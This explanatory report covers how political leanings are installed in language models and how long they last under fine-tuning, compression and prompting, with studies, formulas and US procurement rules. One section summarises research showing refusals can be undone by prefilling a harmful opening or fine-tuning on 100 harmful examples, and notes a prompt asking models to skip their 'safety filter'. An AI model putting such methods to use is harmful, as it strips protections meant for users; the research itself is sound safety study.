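# How long a language model's political tuning lasts under later training, compression and prompting

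## How a political orientation is put into a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. ChatGPT and similar assistants run on such models. People ask these assistants about taxes, abortion and immigration, and the answers tend to form a pattern. A model's political orientation is the pattern of positions it expresses on contested political questions. The term describes the model's behaviour and does not imply that the model believes anything.

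Developers shape a model's political orientation in training, partly on purpose and partly by accident. Anyone who downloads a model or rents a company's service for customizing one can also shape it, at low cost. It is less clear how long the result lasts after other people retrain the model, compress it or write new instructions for it. Most experiments measure a model's politics only before and just after the political tuning.

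### From raw text to an assistant

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training begins with an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment). Training then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable, by lowering the sum of −log p(token | all earlier tokens). A model that has had only this training is called a base model. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, because web pages also contain lists of questions.

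That habit makes the politics of a base model hard to read. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 conversational models and five base models. Most of the conversational models scored left of centre. The base models scored close to the centre, but so did a dummy that answered at random, and about 42% of the base models' replies were unusable, against 11% for the conversational ones. Rozado treats the base-model result as inconclusive. The common left lean may come from the pretraining text and show only once a model can hold a conversation, or it may come from the later training. The source of the lean bears on what a tuned model would return to if the tuning wore off.

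Fine-tuning continues a model's training with the same calculations but on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically questions paired with the answers the developer wants. Because the model has already learned grammar and general knowledge, a few hundred or a few thousand examples can change how it answers and what positions it takes.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses W + (α/r)BA, where B and A are two thin tables, r is their width and α is a scaling constant. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and r = 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

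Preference tuning works from comparisons: for each question there is a preferred answer and a rejected one. In the reinforcement-learning version, the comparisons first train a scoring program, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scoring program. It sets the model in training against a frozen copy of its earlier self and lowers

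−log σ( β [ log( p(preferred) / p₀(preferred) ) − log( p(rejected) / p₀(rejected) ) ] ),

where p is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, p₀ is the frozen copy's probability for the same answer, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer more strongly than the copy did. A small β lets the model travel further from its starting point. For political tuning, the two answers can simply be a conservative and a progressive reply to the same question.

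System prompts and steering can both change a model's political answers without changing its weights. A system prompt is text that whoever runs the model places before the user's message, such as an instruction to stay out of party politics. Steering changes the model's activations, the long lists of intermediate numbers it computes as it runs. It replaces the activations h with h + cv, where v is a chosen direction, such as the average difference between the activations on left-wing and right-wing text, and c sets the strength. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports shifting models' political answers in several languages by steering the outputs of selected attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another.

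System prompts and steering vectors work only while someone applies them. If someone copies the model's files without them, the copy lacks the orientation they produced. A change to the weights is stored in the files and copied with them, so later training or compression can alter it.

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision so that the model uses fewer computing resources. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a few permitted values. Political tuning may consist of many small adjustments to the weights, and rounding could in principle erase some of them. Distillation trains a second model, the student, on the outputs of the first, the teacher. The student does not need the teacher's weights, and it can pick up a political orientation only to the extent that the teacher's outputs carry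 one.

### A lean, a habit of neutrality, or silence

Political tuning is not always meant to favour one side. Suppose a user asks whether the government should raise taxes on the wealthy. Each invented answer below is typical of a different kind of tuning.

| What the tuning installed | Example answer |
|---|---|
| A lean: an orientation that favours one side | "No. People who build businesses should keep what they earn, and higher taxes drive away the investment that creates jobs." |
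| A neutrality disposition: a habit of presenting several sides, or declining to take one, on contested questions | "Supporters argue that it would fund public services and narrow inequality. Opponents argue that it would discourage investment. Much depends on how you weigh those aims." |
| Topic suppression: a habit of refusing, deflecting or giving an official line on certain topics | "I can't discuss tax policy. Is there something else I can help with?" |

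A neutral answer gives the arguments without a verdict, whereas suppression withholds both. These also fail differently from a political lean, which can fade gradually along a left-right scale. When neutrality fails, the model starts taking sides, and the neutrality training does not determine which side. When suppression fails, the model starts discussing the topic, possibly in a fairly balanced way.

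Political questionnaires tend to blur these differences. Rozado points out that a score near the centre can come from consistently moderate answers or from strong answers on both sides that cancel out. In the same study, GPT-4 gave unusable answers about a third of the time, mostly because it disclaimed any political preferences. The testing script then asked again, up to ten times. Repeating the question is a reasonable way to find out which side a model will pick under pressure, but it doesn't reliably detect a tendency to avoid picking one.

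### How little it takes to install a lean

Rozado (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Danger in the Machine*, a brief for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank. Rozado fine-tuned an OpenAI model called GPT Davinci on 354 right-leaning answers to political test questions and 224 longer answers, and enlarged the set by using another model to reword the questions. The computing cost less than $300. The resulting model, RightWingGPT, scored right of centre on political tests that were not used in training.

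The 2024 study repeated the exercise with more data and three targets. Rozado used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5 two epochs, or passes through the data, for each:

| Model | Text snippets | Tokens | Main sources, besides machine-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RightWingGPT | 31,848 | 6.8 million | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, books by Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton |
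| LeftWingGPT | 34,434 | 7.6 million | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*, books by Joseph Stiglitz and Bill McKibben |
| DepolarizingGPT | 14,293 | 17.1 million | The Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank, and a book by Steve McIntosh |

RightWingGPT moved to the right on all four two-axis tests, LeftWingGPT moved to the left, and DepolarizingGPT ended up nearer the centre on average. The other seven tests gave similar results. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest, but it showed that one academic with a modest budget could set a model's political orientation. Rozado did not then train the three models for another purpose and retest them.

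Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, used two models that anyone can download, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared several kinds of training data. They started with posts from Truth Social, a social network with a conservative audience, and from Democratic-leaning forums on Reddit. A larger model, Llama3-70B, discarded the poor posts and wrote a question for each of the others. It then wrote two opposed answers to such questions, one to prefer and one to reject. In the right-leaning set, for example, the preferred answer about President Biden's policies lists the harm they did, and the rejected answer lists their benefits. This produced 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning comparisons, enough for DPO with a LoRA correction on a single graphics processor.

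GPT-4 graded the models during training on a scale from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). Llama3-8B came close to 20 when it trained on the right-leaning posts with their matching questions, and training on the paired answers also moved both models in the intended directions. The models' results on the Political Compass, a questionnaire with an economic and a social axis, were consistent with these grades. Training on posts without questions had much less effect, so the format of the data mattered as well as its politics.

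However, the grading used only five prompts, two of which were identical. Sample answers also suggest that the political lean was inconsistent. A right-tuned Mistral-7B called public education "a joke", while a left-tuned one called it a fundamental right. But when asked about its own ideology, the left-tuned model described itself as a libertarian who believes in the rule of law.

### Training on one topic, movement on another

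Both of those projects trained on politics in general. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on a single topic would change a model's answers on others. They assembled about 6,000 opinion questions on guns and crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, and had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each, without naming either side. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B on roughly 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from one topic and one side, after removing any question that touched on another topic.

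GPT-4 classified the tuned models' answers as left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning. A model's score is the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones, so it ranges from −1 to 1. The rows below come from Chen and colleagues' full results and all concern right-leaning training.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Left / right answers before | Left / right answers after | Score |
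|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Race | Science | 56.5% / 4.8% | 6.0% / 40.5% | −0.52 to +0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 | Guns | Immigration | 59.5% / 30.5% | 9.8% / 80.7% | −0.29 to +0.71 |
| Llama-2-7B | Guns | Immigration | 50.0% / 48.1% | 40.8% / 38.8% | −0.02 to −0.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | Immigration | Guns | 51.8% / 46.1% | 52.1% / 26.9% | −0.06 to −0.25 |

The shift in GPT-3.5 is large and looks similar for other combinations of topics. But training Llama-2-7B on right-leaning answers about guns did not change its score on immigration, and training it on right-leaning answers about immigration moved its answers on guns to the left. Training on one topic therefore commonly shifts answers on others, but not for every model and pair of topics.

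GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and graded the results, so it might have been recognizing its own style. To check this, Chen and colleagues gave the tuned models the Political Compass questions and had a different model, Claude 3 Sonnet, grade the replies. The right-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 still moved right, by 0.63 to 0.89 points, and those of Llama-2-7B by 0.03 to 0.34. Another limitation is that the researchers normally prompted the models for an answer reflecting a distinct political ideology, with "neutral" as one of the options. The percentages are therefore a better guide to the side a model takes when pressed than to the views it would express unprompted in ordinary use.

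Some of these shifts required fewer than 1,000 pairs. In further runs on Llama-2-7B, 100 pairs about gender were enough to move the model's answers on the economy and on race in either direction. Its answers on immigration moved to about −0.7 with 100 left-leaning pairs but hardly moved with 100 right-leaning ones. The researchers also mixed 1,000 political pairs into Alpaca, a general-purpose training set of 52,000 examples, and the model still shifted, although only about 2% of the mixture was political. Alpaca by itself moved the model somewhat to the left, which is a small case of drift, or political movement caused by training that was not meant to change politics.

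### Whether newer models are harder to move

Fine-tuning and prompting both seem to shift the political orientation of recent models. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on left- or right-leaning answers about economics and saw matching shifts on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), every model with 70 billion or more weights moved to the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass when prompted to adopt a left-libertarian persona, and GPT-5.1 showed a similar pattern in an exploratory test.

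Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models may even be easier to shift politically, but they compared only four models, and Llama-2-13B shifted less than the smaller Llama-2-7B. They suggest that the 13B model already leaned so far left that it had little room to go further. None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026.

In one comparison, the content of the fine-tuning data seems to have affected a model's politics more than the act of fine-tuning itself. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) compared political and control data for the same kind of task. Gemma, an open model from Google, shifted on the test's social axis after it was trained to classify politically charged text (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). After training on the control text, the difference did not meet the study's threshold (p = 0.04, against a cut-off of 0.01). These p-values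 measure the strength of the evidence for a shift, not its size.

### Why buyers care whether it lasts

Other companies often change a model after its developer releases it. They fine-tune an open model for customer service or legal work, quantize it to fit their hardware, or use it to train a smaller model. Resellers add their own system prompts and filters to models they did not build. A model that its developer tuned to be neutral may therefore not be neutral by the time it reaches the customer.

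Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, allows US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles" (*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, 2025). The first, truth-seeking, requires accuracy, objectivity and candour about uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools and forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing such things as the system prompt and evaluations. If it breaks the contract terms, it may have to pay for its model's removal.

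Drift is hard to place in this scheme. A model that shifted politically because someone fine-tuned it on insurance claims would no longer be neutral, even though no developer intended the change. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) partly addresses this problem. In this guidance, Vought, as director of the Office of Management and Budget, applied the requirements to any language model an agency buys, regardless of how it will be deployed or further modified. Agencies that want more detail may ask a vendor that did not develop the model to disclose what it has added, including fine-tuning, system prompts and filters. Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance lapses after two years unless the office extends it.

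The contract language has since softened. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the clause that the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, issued that autumn. The clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgments, and asks contractors for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* and called the original requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually". The executive order still stands, and contractors must still supply documentation tied to its principles on request.

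The government also keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". According to Will, a contractor has seven calendar days to report any change that materially increases the bias of a model's outputs. The contractor would have to measure the model's politics before and after a new round of fine-tuning, or before and after shrinking the model by quantization, to know whether it must report the change.

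## What it means for a political orientation to last

Political tuning lasts to the extent that its effect remains after someone changes the model again. Measuring this takes three scores from the same test: one for the original model, one for the model just after its political tuning, and one after the later change. Retention is the share of the installed shift that is left:

retention = (score after the later change − original score) / (score after tuning − original score)

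Suppose a model's political answers are scored from −1, where every answer leans left, to +1, where every answer leans right. The model starts at −0.40, and political tuning moves it to +0.20. A company then fine-tunes the model on customer-service conversations, and its score falls to −0.10. The tuning moved the score by 0.60, and 0.30 of that shift remains, so retention is 0.5. Retention would be 1 if the whole shift had survived and 0 if the model had returned to its original score.

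### Separating the tuning from everything else

Customer-service training might also move a model that nobody had tuned politically. To check, a researcher can give the same training to a copy of the original model. Suppose the copy moves from −0.40 to −0.30. The tuned model, at −0.10, is now only 0.20 to the right of the copy, whereas it used to be 0.60 to the right. The original tuning therefore accounts for a third of the gap, not the half that the simple formula gives. With this control, the calculation becomes

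controlled retention = (tuned model after the later change − untuned copy after the same change) / (score after tuning − original score)

Other changes need their own controls. To test a new system prompt, the researcher gives the untuned copy the same prompt. For quantization, the researcher quantizes both models, and for distillation, the researcher also distills a second student from the untuned teacher.

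The control also helps distinguish three outcomes. Relapse is movement back toward the orientation the model had before its tuning. Drift is unintended movement in any direction. Replacement happens when later training installs a new lean that overrides the old one. The scores below are again invented, and both models start at +0.20 and −0.40, as before.

| Outcome | Tuned model afterwards | Untuned copy afterwards | Retention | Controlled retention |
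|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relapse | −0.30 | −0.40 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Drift to the right | +0.30 | −0.30 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Replacement by a left lean | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.67 | 0 |
| Replacement by a stronger right lean | +0.60 | +0.60 | 1.67 | 0 |

The outcome is easiest to misread when new training replaces the original tuning with a stronger right lean. The new training explains the whole score, because the untuned copy ends up in the same place, but the simple formula gives 1.67, as though the original tuning had grown. Outcomes can also combine. In the customer-service example, the training pushed the untuned copy 0.10 to the right, yet the tuned model moved 0.30 to the left, so drift hid part of its relapse.

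Average scores cannot always distinguish relapse from replacement. A new orientation might average −0.40, like the original, while being further left on immigration and further right on taxes. Comparing the answers question by question would reveal the difference.

Both formulas divide by the size of the installed shift, so a small shift magnifies any measurement error. If each of the four scores in the customer-service example has an independent standard error of 0.05, the controlled retention of 0.33 has a standard error of about 0.12. If the tuning had moved the model by only 0.10, the same errors in the scores would give a standard error of about 0.75, too large to tell full survival from complete loss. It therefore makes sense to test durability only on tuning that clearly worked.

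### When the aim was neutrality

A disposition towards neutrality needs another measure because, as Rozado noted, strong answers on opposite sides can average out to the centre. Suppose tuning moves a model from −0.40 to 0 by teaching it to present both sides. After later training, the model gives strongly left-wing answers (−1) to half the questions and strongly right-wing answers (+1) to the other half. Its average is still 0, so its retention is 1, even though it no longer presents both sides. Averaging the absolute values of the scores would reveal the change, because that average rises from 0 to 1.

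Something similar happens with real models. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight open-weight models. They recorded how often each model chose an outer option ("strongly agree" or "strongly disagree") and how often its choice pointed left-libertarian. Random answering would give 50% on both measures. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, chose an outer option for almost 80% of the statements, but it landed near the centre of the compass because exactly half of its choices pointed left-libertarian and the other half cancelled them out.

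Milder answers can also be mistaken for neutral ones. When the researchers told Gemma 3 27B, a much larger model, to answer as a centrist, its use of the outermost options on economic statements fell from 61% to 21%. But the share of its economic answers that leaned left fell only from 71% to 64%, and the direction of its answers on social statements barely changed.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure even-handedness

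The two developers have published tests that look at written answers instead of positions on a compass. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 then grades the answers for five kinds of bias:

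- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to engage without a good reason

Bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. Charged liberal prompts pulled the models furthest from objectivity, so a test with only calm questions would have missed much of the bias.

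Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, from essays to funny stories. A Claude model checks whether both requests received equally deep and helpful answers, which Anthropic calls even-handedness. It also checks whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refused.

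A model can score high on one of these measures and much lower on another. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% on even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its responses. A model can do well on even-handedness by writing an equally good one-sided essay for whichever party the user supports, which is a kind of fairness but differs from presenting both sides in a single answer. A durability study should therefore specify which of the two behaviors it is tracking.

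Anthropic still uses this test and now reports results with and without its consumer app's system prompt, which instructs the model to be even-handed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, gives an even-handedness score of 98.3% without the prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Results without the prompt are more useful for judging durability, because businesses that build on the model supply their own prompts. Anthropic has since reported 99% for its Claude 5.5 models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). That site is machine-run and found no details of the number of pairs or the grader used for the 99% figure.

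Both developers use a language model as the grader. In Anthropic's 2025 checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But consistent graders can still make mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request. A grader with that weakness could score topic suppression as neutrality. Andrew Hall of Stanford Graduate School of Business and two coauthors instead measured slant as users perceive it, and found that users overwhelmingly see some of the most popular models as left-leaning.

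Neither developer designed its test to measure durability. Anthropic's test covers only single replies and mostly US politics. But Anthropic has released its prompts and grading instructions, so anyone could run the test on an open model before and after fine-tuning it.

### How far unrelated training moves a test score

The Political Compass Test, which many fine-tuning studies use, has 62 statements and scores each axis from −10 to +10. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* examines how stable those scores are in four open models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon and Gemma. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on each of eight datasets, one political and one neutral for each of four tasks (classification, conversation, question answering and summarization). They tested the original and fine-tuned versions with ten prompt wordings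 and eight combinations of generation settings, which produced 2,693 complete tests.

Before any fine-tuning, the wording of the prompt significantly affected the economic scores of all four models and the social score of Gemma. Settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, mostly had little effect.

Fine-tuning also shifted the scores, and neutral text did so about as often as political text. Across 32 combinations of model, task and axis, neutral text caused a significant shift in 26 and political text in 24. The earlier example, in which Gemma's social score shifted clearly only after training on political text, is therefore not typical. These counts include some weak results. At a cutoff of p < 0.01, neutral text shifted Gemma's social score in one task instead of three.

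The scores shifted similarly often but by different amounts. The table gives the size of some average shifts on the economic axis, regardless of direction.

| Model | Task | After neutral text | After political text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Summarization | 4.28 points (scientific papers) | 2.36 points (political news) |
| Llama 3 | Question answering | 3.20 points (mathematics) | 0.40 points (political questions) |
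| Llama 3 | Conversation | 2.17 points (general conversations) | 0.07 points (political conversations) |
| Mistral | Classification | 0.43 points (film reviews) | 3.29 points (news articles) |

It is unclear why training on summaries of scientific papers should shift a model's economic score by four points. The training may have changed the positions the model expresses, or how it responds to questionnaires. The experiment does not show which, and the researchers take the result as a reason to doubt such tests. Either way, without an untuned copy given the same training for comparison, they could easily have mistaken a shift of this size for the loss of earlier political tuning.

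### Why one test run is not enough

Debevc and colleagues varied the test itself much more widely. They used eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they sampled 300 combinations of factors including language (14 were available), instructions, context, answer labels and option order. They calculated the model's expected score from the probability it gave to each of the four options, rather than from written answers.

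They also reconstructed the test's unpublished scoring rule by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website. Only 18 statements count towards the economic score, so each answer affects it a lot. Answering every question at random would produce economic scores with a standard deviation of about 2 points. A model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score about 4.4 points towards authoritarianism on the social axis, whatever its politics.

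The researchers dealt with this problem by also reversing the options and their labels and averaging the results, so that the habit of picking the first option cancels out. But a model that always picks the first option, regardless of its content, now scores at the centre, which is another reason not to read a score near zero as neutrality.

Changing the language alone often shifted scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The shifts did not follow a simple divide between widely used languages and those with less training data. A model told to play a left-libertarian generally stayed closer to that corner in every language. Debevc and colleagues therefore see the differences mainly as measurement drift rather than evidence that a model has separate politics for each language. Quantization had the smallest effect of the factors they varied, at least in the four largest models.

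It might seem that running the same prompt many times would solve the problem. But the uncertainty in a score has two parts:

total variance = average variance within each prompt + variance between the prompts' average scores

Repeating a prompt only reduces the uncertainty that comes from variation in the answers to that prompt. Lowering the temperature makes those answers more predictable, but it also makes the model's score more sensitive to small changes in wording. A model that always gives its most probable answer can therefore look very stable when a question is repeated word for word, yet change its answer when the question is rephrased.

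Some changes in wording shift answers in a consistent direction. One version of the instructions told the models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In the chat version of the test, this raised agreement with a statement of racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on a four-step scale. The models had become more likely to agree with whatever statement they were given, and it would be odd to call that a change in their politics.

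### Forced choices and open answers

A forced-choice test removes the option of a balanced reply, so it can reveal a lean that does not appear in open-ended answers. Suppose, as an extreme example, that a model would begin a balanced explanation 98.5% of the time, answer "agree" 1% of the time and answer "disagree" 0.5%. If the test counts only the listed options, the model appears to agree 67% of the time. The preference for "agree" is real, but it would rarely affect an ordinary conversation.

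Debevc and colleagues compared three ways of getting an answer in English. In the direct version, they read the model's probabilities for the four options straight away. In the chat version, the model first wrote a free-text reply and then chose the option that matched it. The third version, run on the Qwen models, repeated the chat version with reasoning mode on, which lets a model work through a problem before it replies.

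Compared with the direct version, ordinary chat moved the scores 0.65 points to the left and 0.72 points in the libertarian direction, but the uncertainty intervals included zero. With reasoning, the differences grew to 1.91 and 1.54 points. These figures are rough because only 12 prompt configurations per model matched exactly between the direct and chat versions, but they suggest that letting a model explain its answers will not necessarily bring it closer to the centre. The chat version still ended in a forced choice, so its scores could not show whether the written replies were balanced.

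Instructions can force a model to choose a side without a questionnaire. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that when researchers told two models to name one candidate in US midterm races and not to hedge, Grok chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT chose Democrats in 97%. OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. A word limit can have a similar but milder effect. The Washington Post asked chatbots for 30-word answers, according to Világgazdaság's *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Thirty words leave little room for a second side, although Google's Gemini included one in most of its answers.

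Open-ended tests can also pick up bias that forced choices miss. A model might decline to agree or disagree with a tax policy, for instance, but still describe the arguments for it in much more detail than the arguments against. OpenAI objects that multiple-choice tests cover only a small part of everyday use. A claim that a model has stayed neutral therefore needs evidence from open-ended answers.

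### What a sound durability experiment needs

The basic design has four measurements:

| | Before the later change | After the later change |
|---|---|---|
| Politically tuned model | Did the tuning work? | How much of it is left? |
| Untuned copy | Where did the model start? | What does the change do by itself? |

The experiments by Rozado, Agiza and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues cover only the left-hand column, and *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* covers only the bottom row. None of them includes the top-right measurement, which is needed to calculate retention.

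All four measurements should use the same set of prompts, with varied wordings and option orders. In Gemma and Mistral, the effect of fine-tuning depended on the wording of the prompt, so the measured retention could also differ from one prompt to another. The set should include both forced-choice and open-ended questions, some on topics absent from the tuning data. For the open-ended answers, the researchers should record refusals separately from balanced replies and use a grader other than the model that wrote the training examples.

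Researchers also need to check that the later change has not damaged the model. If a model starts answering at random, its score will drift towards zero. This will look like a relapse if the original tuning installed a strong lean, and like perfect retention if it installed neutrality. For a lean, measuring whether the answers still point in a consistent direction, as Debevc and colleagues did, helps to rule out damage, but for neutrality researchers would have to read the replies or test the model on ordinary tasks.

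Finally, the experiment should repeat the later training with different random seeds and measure the model at several points during each run. A tuned model might have a retention of 0.9 after 100 customer-service examples and 0.2 after 10,000, so a retention figure means little without the amount of later training.

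## Neutral answers and the partisan knowledge beneath them

A model may give balanced answers on every political test and still contain detailed information about how Republicans and Democrats talk. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, therefore separates two kinds of neutrality. Functional neutrality concerns only the text a model writes. Structural neutrality would mean that the model's activations had no partisan organization either. Tam, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, argues that tuning produces neutral text on top of an intact partisan structure. The argument has four steps:

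1. After tuning, the model's activations still contain a partisan direction, along which Republican and Democratic text separate.
2. Tuning has only disconnected this direction from the text the model writes.
3. Some later change can reconnect it.
4. The model's neutrality is therefore fragile.

If this is right, later fine-tuning could quickly undo political tuning, because it would only have to restore a connection rather than teach the model partisan content.

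### Shallow training in the case of refusals

The idea that tuning is shallow comes from research on safety training, in which developers teach models to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the probabilities that safety-trained models and their base models assigned to each token of harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less for the rest. A refusal usually begins with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", and the training had mainly made such phrases more likely.

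The first few words of a reply therefore strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. When the researchers began replies from the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they began a safety-trained model's replies with the opening of a harmful answer, the share rose from near zero to over 50%. Six steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and those steps changed the model's predictions most for the first few tokens.

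Political neutrality may depend less on a reply's opening than refusal does. A refusal can be a single sentence, but a balanced answer has to keep presenting both sides until it ends, so training on balanced answers affects many more tokens. Qi and colleagues did not study politics, but a comparable political test would begin the model's reply with a partisan sentence and check whether the rest returned to balance.

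Safety training doesn't have to be this shallow. Qi and colleagues made refusals more robust by training on answers that start out harmful and then turn into a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training schedule that, summed over the whole answer, suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly as standard DPO. The difference was still large 20 to 100 tokens into the answer.

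A model's activations can also carry a signal that its text does not reflect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that as a model writes a harmful answer, its activations distinguish that answer from a harmless one increasingly clearly. The signal is clearest when researchers insert the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Tam describes a similar gap between activations and text for politics.

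### One model before and after tuning

Tam compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Meta had tuned the Instruct version to act as an assistant, in several rounds that combined fine-tuning on example answers with DPO.

To find the partisan direction, Tam trained a probe, which is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. The training data were 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, labelled by party. The probe learns a direction ω and gives each text a partisan score

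s = h · ω,

where h is the model's activation for the text. Positive scores correspond to Republican text and negative ones to Democratic text. At layer 18 of the model's 32 layers, the probe reached a cross-validated AUC of 0.935. In other words, given one Republican and one Democratic tweet that it had not seen before, it would give the Republican tweet the higher score 93.5% of the time.

Tam then gave both models 84 sentence openings to complete, including "Abortion access in America should be" and "The best way to cook a steak is". The base model often took sides, but not always the same side. It continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and called Donald Trump's presidency "a disaster for the environment". Instruct described the Medicare proposal and listed key aspects of the presidency. The two models gave similar advice on cooking steak.

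| Partisan score across the 84 prompts | Base model | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | about 0.4 |
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

The scores became much more uniform, but Tam trained the probe only on Instruct's activations and warns that the base model's scores may not indicate partisanship. The highest base-model score, for "The Heritage Foundation promotes", is about 12 standard deviations above the average Republican tweet. No real tweet is likely to be that partisan, so something other than partisanship probably contributes to the score. Training a second probe on the base model would show whether tuning preserved the original partisan direction or Instruct has a somewhat different one.

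The base model's answers also suggest that a model that lost its neutrality could favor whichever side the wording of the question suggested. Its average score might then hardly change.

### Features that went silent

Tam looked inside the partisan direction with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, or feature, tends to respond to a recognizable kind of text. The dictionary had 32,768 features, of which 64 could be active at once. After reading the tweets that activated the most partisan features, Tam picked out five with clear political content:

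- attacks on President Biden
- progressive advocacy
- Republican opposition messages
- crime and inflation
- social-justice arguments about abortion and guns

Some of these five features were active on some of the 84 prompts in the base model, but all five were at zero on every prompt in Instruct. Instruct used 244 different features across the prompts, compared with 706 in the base model.

The features were inactive in Instruct on these particular prompts, but tuning had not switched them off, since Tam originally found them in Instruct's own responses to tweets. The change from the base model was also small, because the features were seldom active there. The anti-Biden feature responded to one prompt, about the Heritage Foundation. The social-justice feature responded to six, three of which were about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. In addition, the autoencoder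 keeps only the 64 strongest features for each activation, so a feature that ranked 65th would read as zero.

The comparison also doesn't isolate political tuning. The two models shared only 28% of their active features on an average prompt, and Meta's training of Instruct to answer questions in an organized, formal style could account for part of that difference. One feature that responds to numbered points and formal citations contributed more than any other to Instruct's partisan score on 83 of the 84 prompts. It pushes the score towards the Republican side because Republicans wrote 18 of the 20 tweets that Tam examined for it. A useful control would be a model with the same assistant training but no examples of political balance.

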